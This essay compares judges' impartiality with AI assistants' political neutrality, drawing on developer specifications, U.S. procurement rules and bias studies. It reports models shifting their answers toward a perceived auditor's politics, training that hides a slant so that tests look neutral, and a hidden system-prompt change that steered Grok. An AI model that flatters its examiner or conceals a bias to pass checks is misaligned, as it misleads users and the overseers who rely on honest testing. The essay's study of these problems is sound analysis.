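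Paired prompts and surveys can give different results for the same model, and both can be right. A model may write equally good essays for and against abortion rights and still pick the same answer whenever a survey question requires a choice. Similarly, the judges in Kahan's experiment divided politically over climate change but not over the legal problems. The paired prompts are the better guide for someone who wants an essay, while the survey result matters more to someone who asks the model which side it would choose.

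The survey result may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put survey questions to six models, sometimes adding that the question came from a conservative or from a progressive Democrat. Answers moved about eight times as far to the right for the conservative as to the left for the progressive, and all six models showed the same pattern. One explanation, which the paper's title suggests, is that models already answer as if the examiner were on the left. If so, part of their apparent political leaning comes from adapting their answers to the examiner's presumed views.

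Paired prompts are still not sufficient, because they ask for help with one side or the other, and a model could pass every pair while slanting its answers to people who take no side. IssueBench found this slant in responses to requests as plain as "write a blog about" an issue. In Stray's study, the default answers from Claude Opus 4.6 also pleased liberals somewhat more than conservatives. A developer therefore needs to test neutral requests separately.

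### Does testing appearances reward concealment?

A developer that wants its model to look neutral may teach it to hide a slant without removing the slant. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared how Llama 3.1 8B completed the same 84 openings before and after its training as an assistant. The original version continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, and used "we" when continuing one about the American Civil Liberties Union. The trained version described both organizations from the outside and summarized the arguments about abortion neutrally.

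Tam also measured the model's internal activity along the partisan direction that *The Amplifying Mirror* described. Scores for the 84 openings spanned a range of 1.75 before training and 0.40 afterwards. But the direction was still there, and Tam warns that a system that inferred and amplified a user's politics could bring the partisan writing back.

Tam takes this to mean that the left-leaning results in other studies may come from forced-choice questions. That goes too far for this model, because its writing also leaned towards Democratic voters in IssueBench, which did not force a choice and used far more prompts.

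A separate question is whether the trained model is concealing anything. No code of conduct requires judges to forget what they think, and if the model's partisan knowledge has no effect on its answers, that is much like the discipline we expect of a judge. This discipline may fail under pressure, which testers can check with angry prompts, long conversations and users who announce their politics.

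Training that removes an answer's loaded words but not its slant conceals the slant. Readers who didn't know which studies a summary of gun research had left out would rate it as fair, so survey scores would improve. Stray suggests training models on predicted approval, which would directly reward this concealment unless somebody also checked what the answers left out.

The judicial standard guards against this by assuming that the reasonable observer knows everything the judge knows, so a judge can't pass the test by hiding a friendship with one of the parties. The equivalent for an assistant would be an observer who has seen the developer's internal test results, including the unfavorable ones. A judge who fails the test is also replaced by a colleague, whereas a developer can keep adjusting the same model until it passes. This makes it more important for developers to test conduct as well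 as appearance, and to keep some of the test prompts out of training.

### Who sets the standard

Testing for the appearance of impartiality could also give power to whoever complains most. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its even-handedness test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The administration had ordered that AI for government contractors be ideologically neutral. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall points out that the administration's effort doesn't yet explain how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid becoming government censorship. The timing shows why a developer needs a standard that doesn't change under political pressure, though it doesn't make Anthropic's test a bad one.

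Stray's measure is more vulnerable to strategic rating than it looks. Suppose conservatives marked every answer down by 0.1, whatever they thought of it. The balanced answer would then score 0.58 with them and 0.69 with liberals, so it would no longer count as neutral. To make the scores equal again, the assistant would have to move its answer about two-fifths of the way towards the conservative essay, assuming approval changes steadily between the two. If liberals did this instead, the assistant would have to move about a third of the way towards their essay. The study's participants had no reason to rate this way, but organized groups would have one if companies trained their models on the ratings.

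When someone complains that a judge appears biased, courts ask what evidence supports the complaint. By the same standard, a user's claim that an AI assistant is biased against gun owners shows nothing by itself. If the user can show that the assistant gave unequal replies to two matching requests, that raises a reasonable question, even if nobody else has complained.

### Looking for a reasonable observer

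No current test uses an observer who is both well informed and independent. Survey respondents are independent of the developers, but they see answers without the research behind them or the reply someone on the other side would have received. Anthropic's grader is better informed because it reads both replies and applies written criteria, but, like OpenAI's grader, it is made by the company whose models it grades.

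*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, instead used a panel of AI models as graders, including Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, partly because their political tendencies differ. It gave them a definition of neutrality, then repeated part of the test without the definition to see how much the wording mattered. Developers could also use such a panel to grade assistants' answers, though it may be less politically varied than it seems, since most leading models lean the same way.

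A developer could give part of this job to a small panel of people with opposing views on an issue. The panel would see both replies to a pair of prompts, without the model's name, along with the developer's rule and a summary of the evidence, checked by experts from both sides. Its members would say whether an opponent could reasonably complain, and why. This would cost far less than surveying 10,000 people, and the reasons would help the developer tell a real fault from dislike of the other side. Panel members would still disagree at times, as Anthropic's human raters did on about one pair in seven, and a developer should publish these disagreements instead of reporting only an average.

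## When a judge must answer and when an assistant should

Judges must leave a case if a reasonable observer could doubt their impartiality. Otherwise they must decide it, however unpleasant the subject. An assistant has no such duty when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. It can explain the law and the arguments without taking a side, and this doesn't affect the outcome of anyone's lawsuit. Developers therefore have to decide when an assistant should hold back, a choice judges seldom have.

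### The duty to decide

Rule 2.7 of the American Bar Association's model code covers a judge's duty to decide cases. The version in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 5-302.7. Responsibility to decide* requires judges to "hear and decide" the matters assigned to them, unless the disqualification rule or another law requires them to withdraw. Under a comment to the rule, judges should not use disqualification to avoid "difficult, controversial, or unpopular issues". Doing so would shift the work to colleagues and could bring the court into disfavor. The Supreme Court of Missouri excuses a judge when recusal is "appropriate", which gives a judge with a doubtful conflict slightly more room to step aside.

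French law is stricter. Under Article 4 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1804, prosecutors can charge a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or incomplete.

Judges have a duty to rule because refusing to rule still affects the outcome. If a landlord changes the locks and the judge won't rule, the landlord keeps the apartment. Courts also have rules for deciding cases when the judge can't tell who is right. In a civil case with evenly balanced evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. An assistant has no similar rule for deciding which side of the abortion debate should lose if the arguments seem evenly balanced, but it doesn't have to pick a side.

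### Recusal and the rule of necessity

Recusal is a judge's withdrawal from a case because of a real or apparent conflict. The parties normally wait longer but still get a decision, because another judge takes over. The U.S. Supreme Court is an exception, since it has no substitute justices. Rehnquist gave this as a reason for staying on *Laird v. Tatum*. If he had withdrawn and the other eight justices had split evenly, the lower court's ruling would have stood and the legal question would have remained unsettled nationally.

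When every available judge has the same conflict of interest, the rule of necessity allows a judge to hear the case anyway, because otherwise no one could decide it. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over laws that had stopped or reduced their pay rises in four successive years. Every federal judge, including the justices, had a financial interest in the outcome. The Supreme Court decided the case, and the judges won for two of the four years. The Court traced the rule back to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because nobody had provided for a replacement.

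The rule also covers emergencies, such as an urgent request for a restraining order when only one judge is available. Under a comment in the model code, that judge must disclose the possible conflict on the record and try to transfer the case as soon as practicable.

### Why refusing a topic is a poor kind of recusal

A judge who steps aside needs a specific reason, such as a spouse who works for one of the parties. An assistant that won't discuss abortion has only the reason that the subject is controversial, which the comment on Rule 2.7 rejects. The assistant also doesn't pass the question to anyone else. The user may give up without an answer, or try another assistant and get an answer from a model with much the same leaning.

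An assistant is in a position closer to that of a judge with a conflict of interest when a question concerns its own developer. In one example, OpenAI (2025) requires its assistant to write a critique of the company for not releasing all its models openly, and treats a refusal as a violation. The rule of necessity supports answering, because some questions affect the developer of every commercial assistant. If a user asks whether governments should regulate AI companies more strictly, sending them to a competitor doesn't remove the conflict. The assistant should mention the conflict and then give the arguments.

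Courts can also decline to decide a case under the political question doctrine, which fits assistants better than recusal does. Under this doctrine, federal courts refuse to decide certain issues because those issues belong to elected officials. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), challengers objected to election maps that Republicans had drawn in North Carolina and Democrats had drawn in Maryland to favor their own parties. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal courts had no legal standard for deciding how much partisanship was too much. Replacing a judge would not have solved this problem, because it applied to every federal court.

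The majority still described the maps and their effects in detail and pointed to state courts, state legislatures and Congress as places to seek a remedy. On abortion, an assistant can similarly give the facts and arguments, decline to give a verdict, and leave the decision to voters and legislators. *Rucho* also shows the downside of declining. Maryland's map stayed in use, and North Carolina's lasted until a state court blocked it a few months later. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan accused the majority of abandoning the Court's duty.

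Some refusals are just a matter of scope. A bankruptcy judge doesn't grant divorces, and an assistant on a cooking website doesn't have to discuss abortion. That refusal does little harm as long as users can see what the assistant is for.

### OpenAI's rule against avoiding topics

OpenAI's objection to silence goes further than Kagan's. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model caused no significant harm. Its reason, given in the October 2025 specification, is that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. OpenAI lists such refusals as a form of steering, along with psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts.

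The principle works well in OpenAI's own example, a question about Tiananmen Square. The accepted reply describes the pro-democracy protests and the massacre of 1989, and adds that China still censors discussion of them. One unacceptable reply changes the subject, and another describes the square's cultural importance but leaves out the killings. The second is worse in one respect, because a user who knows nothing about 1989 could read it without realizing anything was missing.

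The claim that refusing to answer endorses the status quo works less well for abortion. Texas bans nearly all abortions, while California's constitution protects the right to one. An assistant that refuses to discuss abortion in both states can hardly be endorsing both laws. But its refusal does leave people in both states less informed, including a Texan who needs to know when the ban allows an exception. That is enough to condemn the refusal without calling it an agenda. The term would be fairer if the assistant discussed one party's scandals and refused to discuss the other's.

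OpenAI's argument supports a duty to inform people, but not a duty to give them a verdict. Taken further, it would also rule out withholding an opinion. A campaigner for legal euthanasia could say that a balanced summary leaves the present ban in place, just as a refusal does. OpenAI doesn't accept that conclusion, since it wants its assistant to leave the euthanasia question open. Unlike a refusal, a summary gives people arguments they can use to form a view and vote on it.

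OpenAI forbids its models from avoiding a subject "solely because it is sensitive or controversial", which still allows them to avoid it for other reasons. In 2024, Google had its Gemini chatbot decline many election questions and send users to Google Search. If a model often gets polling places wrong, it is sensible to refer voters to a more reliable source. This is closer to recusal than a bare refusal is, because the user still gets an answer. But this reason applies only to questions the model answers unreliably, so it wouldn't justify refusing to explain how a runoff election works.

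OpenAI also classes the rule as a guideline, its lowest level of authority, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. This suits the cooking website, but a vague instruction to keep things pleasant could lead a general-purpose assistant to drop the rule.

### Facts that courts accept without proof

An assistant that discusses every topic still has to know when to give a plain answer and when to leave a question open. Courts handle part of this problem through judicial notice, in which a judge accepts a fact without requiring either side to prove it.

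Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court accept a fact without proof, which is called judicial notice, only if the fact is "not subject to reasonable dispute". A fact qualifies if it is generally known in the area where the court sits, such as that Manhattan is an island, or if the court can check it in a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question, such as a calendar or an almanac. In 1858, Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer, used an almanac to show that the moon had been low in the sky when a witness claimed to have watched a killing by its light.

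Rule 201 entitles a party to be heard on whether the court should notice a fact, even if the court has already done so. In a civil case, the judge must tell the jury to treat a noticed fact as conclusive, but in a criminal case the jury may reject it.

Rule 201 applies only to adjudicative facts, which concern the particular case, such as where the defendant was on a certain night. It doesn't cover legislative facts, the general facts that judges use to work out what the law should be. Many of the facts that people argue about in politics are legislative facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder.

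A fact that fails the test for judicial notice isn't necessarily in doubt. The party relying on it has to prove it, as with most facts in most trials. An assistant that treated every such fact as a matter of opinion would leave open many questions that evidence can answer.

### How OpenAI sorts questions

The October 2025 specification has a broader scheme. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on good sources and emphasize the view with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental violations of human rights, including slavery and genocide, it should clearly say that they are wrong. (Matters of personal taste, like anchovy ice cream, call only for friendly conversation.)

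OpenAI wants the strongest arguments for each significant view on a subject, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict. If 60 percent of a country favors a policy and the evidence that it works is poor, the instruction doesn't settle how much space the policy's supporters should get. Evidence should decide whether the policy works, but popularity is a better guide to which values the answer should include.

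OpenAI also forbids false neutrality, which is pretending that a question has two reasonable sides when it doesn't. In one example, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only a yes or a no. OpenAI requires the assistant to answer "yes" rather than write an essay on the question's complexity. The same passage also warns the assistant against blanket condemnation and against trying to persuade the user.

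OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganizes the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under the new version, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise treat questions objectively, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that users and businesses may explicitly request a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't choose one by guessing what the user prefers.

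"When asked" can mean two things. A user who requests an essay against a carbon tax has asked for a side, while one who asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea may want help thinking about it. If the second request also counts as asking for a side, the default rarely applies.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. The same is true of some older examples. Whether tall people may play sports, for instance, is obvious without a rule.

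### Six prompts

Harder prompts show more clearly where the two schemes differ. The table uses the October 2025 specification.

| Prompt | Judicial notice | OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 U.S. presidential election? | Yes, from official results | Factual, so give the answer |
| Are humans causing climate change? | Probably, and experts could prove it if not | Factual, so follow the science |
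| Should the country adopt a carbon tax? | No, though some facts behind it may qualify | Give the best arguments on each side |
| Should abortion be legal? | No | Describe laws and views without a stance |
| Should slavery be legal? | No, but the law already forbids it | Say clearly that it is wrong |
| Is a certain senator fit for office? | Only for some facts about the senator | No direct rule, but the nearest example takes no side |

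The schemes agree about the 2020 election. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, which anyone can check in official records. An assistant should say so in the same words to Democrats and Republicans. If a user asks why officials let Biden steal the election, the assistant should correct the premise before answering. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified its guidance on correcting premises like this.

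Even a well-established fact may need to be proved in court. A judge, for example, might prefer to hear from scientists before accepting that humans are warming the planet. An assistant doesn't hold trials, so it can go straight to the evidence, which supports a plain yes when a user asks whether humans are causing climate change.

A 2017 lawsuit shows the limits of that answer. Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies over rising seas. Judge William Alsup accepted the scientific consensus that burning fossil fuels had warmed the planet, which the companies didn't dispute for the purposes of the case. But he dismissed the suit because he thought Congress and the president should weigh the harms of fossil fuels against their benefits. An appeals court later threw out his decision on the ground that the case had not belonged in federal court, but assistants would still do well to follow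 his example of answering the scientific question and leaving the policy question to others.

The schemes differ on slavery. Judicial notice has no category for moral truths, however widely people accept them. A judge doesn't need one for slavery, because the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865. Before that, relying on the law could lead a judge to do great wrong. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, opposed slavery, but in 1851 he refused to free Thomas Sims, who had escaped from slavery in Georgia, and the authorities sent Sims back. Shaw believed federal law left him no choice.

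An assistant can't excuse its answer by pointing to a statute, since no statute tells it what to say about slavery. If it gave arguments for and against, it would be choosing to present slavery as an open question. OpenAI is right to add a category that judicial notice lacks.

### Dividing a mixed question

A question about a carbon tax is partly factual. British Columbia introduced one in 2008, and the economists Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers estimated in 2015 that it had cut the province's emissions by between 5 and 15 percent. An assistant can report that estimate, explain how uncertain it is, and describe who paid more. But it can't use the estimate alone to show that the tax was worth it, because that also depends on how one weighs higher fuel bills today against less warming later, and on how far the government should influence what people buy.

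The two parts aren't always easy to separate. Economists often judge climate policies by the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency put it at $120, $190 or $340 for a ton emitted in 2020, depending on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. The agency based its rates on data about interest rates, but whether market behavior should decide how much future generations count is an ethical question. An assistant that quoted only "$190" would make that choice for the user without mentioning it. It should give the range and explain why the estimates differ.

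Abortion also raises both factual and moral questions. The risks of a procedure, the stages of fetal development and the law in each state are factual matters, and an assistant should be as direct about them as about an election result. It should leave open the moral standing of the fetus and how that weighs against a woman's freedom. Even the choice between "fetus" and "unborn child" can suggest an answer, so an assistant that takes no side still has to choose its words carefully.

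The question of whether a senator is fit for office contains at least three questions. The first is legal, since the Constitution requires a senator to be at least 30, a citizen for nine years and an inhabitant of the state. The second is what the senator has done, including votes, criminal convictions and broken promises. The third is whether that record makes the senator a good choice, which depends on what a voter wants. The assistant should answer the first two fully, even when the facts are damaging, and leave the third to the user.

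An assistant should be especially careful when asked about a politician's mental health. In 1964, a magazine asked American psychiatrists whether the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, although they had not examined him. The American Psychiatric Association later declared it unethical for members to offer a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined. An assistant has less expertise than those psychiatrists, and it hasn't examined the politician either.

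Even slavery raises a question that is still disputed, which is whether prisons may require inmates to work. The Thirteenth Amendment makes an exception for punishment of a crime, and in 2024 California's voters rejected a measure that would have banned forced labor in the state's prisons. An assistant should say that slavery is wrong. If the user then asks about required prison work, it should explain the dispute, including the argument that such work is a form of slavery.

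### Who decides what is contested

Anyone who sorts questions this way makes political choices before the assistant answers. For example, an assistant can't apply OpenAI's category of "fundamental human rights violations" neutrally to abortion. Many opponents believe abortion violates a fetus's right to life, and many supporters believe a ban violates a woman's rights, so both sides could ask the assistant to condemn the other under the same rule. The death penalty raises a similar problem, because the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids it while the U.S. Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it, does not.

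Following expert consensus, as a developer might propose, is right for climate change but works badly when experts present a moral judgment as a finding. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. An assistant that deferred to the profession in 1970 would have told gay users, as a scientific fact, that they were ill. On a pure question of value, such as whether a country should permit abortion, an assistant has no profession to defer to. Doctors know more than other people about the procedure, but not about whose interests should prevail.

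The developer could instead treat a question as open whenever large numbers of people disagree about it. This test explains why abortion is open and slavery isn't. But it would also make the result of the 2020 election an open question, because for years afterward polls found that most Republicans didn't believe Biden had won legitimately, even though the vote count showed that he had. Public agreement can mislead too. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, so the test would have made racial equality in marriage look like a fringe view that an assistant could ignore.

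Anybody can look up how the law has settled a question, and a judge can apply that answer instead of giving a personal one. But the Supreme Court recognized a right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022, and the moral arguments were the same the day after the second ruling as the day before. An assistant that took its moral conclusions from the law would have had to change sides overnight. In 1857, the same Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens. An assistant should report the law accurately without assuming that the law is right.

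Each test suits a different part of a question. Expert consensus is the best guide to the facts, provided the experts are reporting evidence and not a preference. The best sign that a value question is open is that people still disagree after they accept the facts. People who agree on the facts about abortion still disagree about it, whereas the defence of slavery is much weaker without the false claims that many defenders relied on about the people they enslaved.

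This still leaves the developer with some discretion, as we would expect from Fisher and colleagues' objection to the word "reasonable." One way to limit it comes from Rule 201, which lets a party challenge a judge's decision to notice a fact. A developer should likewise publish which kinds of questions it treats as settled, give its reasons, and let outsiders contest them. Within a conversation, the assistant should be able to explain why it answered plainly about the climate but not about a carbon tax.

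Some value questions will remain hard to classify as settled or open. If the developer wrongly treats one as settled, the assistant takes a side in a live dispute. Wrongly treating one as open gives a bad view more respect than it deserves, but users still see the arguments against it. This second mistake is usually less serious, which is a reason to keep the list of settled moral questions short. It can still be serious for some people. A Black woman engaged to a white man in 1958 would have had good reason to resent an assistant that gave her a balanced account of whether the law should let them marry.

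## Independence, accountability and scale

Whoever decides which questions are settled has power over the answers. When a judge decides this, the law protects the judge from outside pressure, a higher court can correct the decision, and the decision usually affects one case. An AI developer has neither that protection nor that review, and its decision can shape the answers millions of people receive.

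### Protection from instructions

The U.S. Constitution lets federal judges stay in office "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to cut their pay. Alexander Hamilton explained in 1788 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." Removing a judge requires a majority of the House to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate to convict, and only eight judges have been removed this way. In 1804 the House impeached Samuel Chase, the justice who had campaigned for John Adams, partly over a political speech to a grand jury. The Senate acquitted him, and Congress has not removed a judge for the content of a ruling since. State judges have weaker protection because most of them must stand for election.

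The Bangalore Principles also require judges to decide independently of their colleagues. A higher court may reverse a ruling, but its president may not call the judge beforehand to ask for a particular result. Party officials in the Soviet Union made such calls so often that the practice became known as "telephone justice".

This protection covers the outcomes of individual cases, not the rules judges apply. A legislature can change the eviction law that every judge must apply, but it can't order a judge to let a particular tenant stay.

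OpenAI designs its models to take instructions, including on outcomes. OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Scale is a second reason to avoid giving a model anything like a judge's tenure. Colleagues can outvote a judge with eccentric views, and a higher court can reverse the judge's rulings. If a model resisted attempts to correct its political leaning, every user would keep getting that leaning until the company withdrew the model.

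An assistant shouldn't have a judge's independence, but its developer can still give up the power to secretly dictate particular answers, as officials do when they telephone a judge about a case. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that told Grok how to respond on a political topic, and then began publishing its system prompts. The harm came from a hidden instruction about one answer, the kind of interference that judicial independence is meant to prevent.

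OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also points out that published rules limit a company by forcing it to make changes openly. The promise is useful, but it covers only system messages. A company could also bias a model during training, which outsiders would find much harder to trace.

### Viewpoints that customers choose

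That promise doesn't extend to other businesses that build on OpenAI's models. In one example in the 2025 specification, a business instructs the assistant to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The correct reply begins with "No" and calls the policy inherently contradictory. Elsewhere, OpenAI accepts a reply in which the assistant claims to have no opinions, but here that reply counts as a violation because it disobeys the business.

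OpenAI acknowledges that the user in this example may not know anyone has changed the default. Its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, and it can act against a business that breaks them. It also expects competition to help, because businesses that restrict users too much should lose them. But users won't leave a website over its slant if they don't notice it. Anthropic takes much the same approach with customers who use its API.

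Businesses have good reasons to set an assistant's viewpoint. A campaign may want a chatbot that explains its candidate's platform, and a debating club may want an opponent that never concedes. People accept that a lawyer argues for only one side because everyone in court knows whom the lawyer represents. The user in OpenAI's example doesn't know whom the assistant represents, and sincerely asked what it believes. A one-sentence disclosure would fix most of the problem: "This service is run by a group that opposes affirmative action, and I answer from its point of view." OpenAI should require such a disclosure whenever a business sets a position on a contested political question.

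### The order against "woke AI"

The U.S. government now places this kind of demand on the AI models it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (The Star, 2025) describes it as the government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI.

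The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A company can satisfy this last requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results.

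The order binds agencies directly and companies only through the contracts they sign. It does not regulate the versions of ChatGPT or Claude that the public uses. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the rules and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the company pays for shutting the model down.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) provided the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every seller must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some uses, such as public chatbots, an agency may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their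 procedures. National security systems and free open-source models are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to check those too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Two of the government's main buyers have since treated the "unbiased AI principles" differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, and the principles were one point of dispute, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking still to come, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban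 on partisan judgments, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer accurately and objectively. On October 20, the Pentagon issued guidance that keeps both principles and under which compliance is mandatory. Buyers can adapt its templates to the risk of each purchase, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

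### Arguments about the order

A government chatbot that explains benefits to citizens should not insert political opinions into its answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy sharply criticizes the administration but supports the aim of nonpartisan government AI. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the December guidance a good starting point. One of the order's examples is also a fair complaint about accuracy, since a leading model had changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

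The order may also demand less than its title suggests. In FIPA's *Trump's order to block woke AI in government*, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies shouldn't find it hard to comply, because the order doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda. On this reading, the neutrality principle is mainly a rule about disclosure, and a rather good one. A federal website that used OpenAI's affirmative action example without telling visitors would break the principle, though a private website doing the same would be following OpenAI's rules.

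Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jewish World Review that the order itself takes a side, because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. The text supports him, since its opening section lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the ideas that distort AI, and includes nothing from the right. At the signing, Trump complained of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A judge who announced before hearing any evidence that only one side's witnesses tend to lie would fail the test of party impartiality.

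The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warns that agency leaders could use the policy's vague wording to punish answers they dislike, and that companies may adjust their models to avoid trouble. Because the public and the government often use versions of the same model, a student researching climate change could get the answer a company had prepared for the Environmental Protection Agency. The center adds that penalizing companies for favoring views the government opposes could violate the First Amendment.

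Later wording is more neutral. The budget office's restatement of the neutrality principle left out the words "such as DEI", and the General Services Administration cut more. But the new clause also lets the government test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A judge would not be independent if her employer could suspend her at any time for reasons it picked later.

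Hamilton's remark about subsistence applies here, although some of the sums are tiny. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency and OpenAI to supply its models for $1, so the government can hardly pressure them by threatening to take that income away. Future contracts could be worth much more. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed trial agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

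There is already some evidence about how evenly officials apply the rule. A coalition that includes Hickok's organization complained that Grok violates the order's own standard, citing conspiratorial answers about South Africa and others that appeared to question the Holocaust death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is an advocate in this dispute, and officials may have unpublished tests, which they could release to answer her. The government can reasonably demand neutral models, but someone other than the officials whose policies the models describe should decide whether a model passes.

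### Answering for mistakes

Litigants can appeal a judge's ruling and take complaints about misconduct to a separate body. Under the federal guidance, by contrast, the company that made a chatbot provides the channel for complaints about its answers. Hickok objects that the company then decides whether anything is wrong, while other users never hear about it. The objection is somewhat unfair, because the guidance also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report bad answers. But that channel is only for staff, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from a government chatbot may have only the company to complain to.

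Published specifications give people a standard to cite in such complaints. OpenAI wants its specification to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", much as a litigant needs to know the law before claiming that a judge misapplied it. In March 2026 the company also released a set of tests that cover as many of the specification's statements as possible. Anthropic has published its political test so that anyone can rerun it. Courts have no equivalent, because nobody can make a judge decide the same case again with the parties' politics reversed.

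Outsiders know much less about what assistants do day to day. Cohen could study so many rulings because courts keep records. Conversations with an assistant are private, as they should be, so outside researchers have to write their own prompts and hope these resemble real ones. A company could let independent auditors examine political conversations from consenting users, with names removed, and publish how often the answers broke the company's rules.

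An assistant's explanations are also less useful than a judge's written reasons. A judge's reasons may be rationalizations, but a higher court can reject them and lawyers can quote them in later cases. If an assistant tells a user that it left out an argument about gun control because the evidence was weak, that may not be the real reason, and the explanation does not bind the assistant in its next conversation.

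None of these checks obliges a company to change anything, whereas a court must accept the reversal of its ruling. When outside researchers find that a model's essays are slanted, the company can fix the model, dispute the method or wait for the next release.

### One model and many judges

The United States has well over a thousand federal judges, appointed by presidents of both parties. An unlucky litigant may get three judges with the same politics, but the next litigant may get three with the opposite politics. Suppose that the leanings of *n* judges vary independently around the center, with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of their leanings then has a standard deviation of

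s / √n

so for 100 judges it is a tenth of what it is for one. Real judges offset each other less than this, because they share a legal training and presidents appoint them in batches.

A single model's leaning doesn't shrink in this way. If it slants its summaries of immigration research a little to the left, a million users get summaries with that slant. OpenAI says its models interact with hundreds of millions of people. Most leading models lean in the same direction, so switching between them offsets less of the slant than one might hope.

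Small effects could therefore matter. Suppose a fifth of Georgia's five million voters asked the same assistant about an election, and its slant led one in 200 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 5,000 switched votes would change the margin by 10,000. Joe Biden won the state in 2020 by 11,779 votes. A slanted judge could have that much influence only by deciding an election lawsuit.

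The share of voters in this example is plausible. A survey of 2,499 people by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that, in the week before Britain's 2024 general election, 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. It is harder to say whether a slant could change one vote in 200.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

The largest experiments on this question appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.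 A control group had no persuasive conversation.

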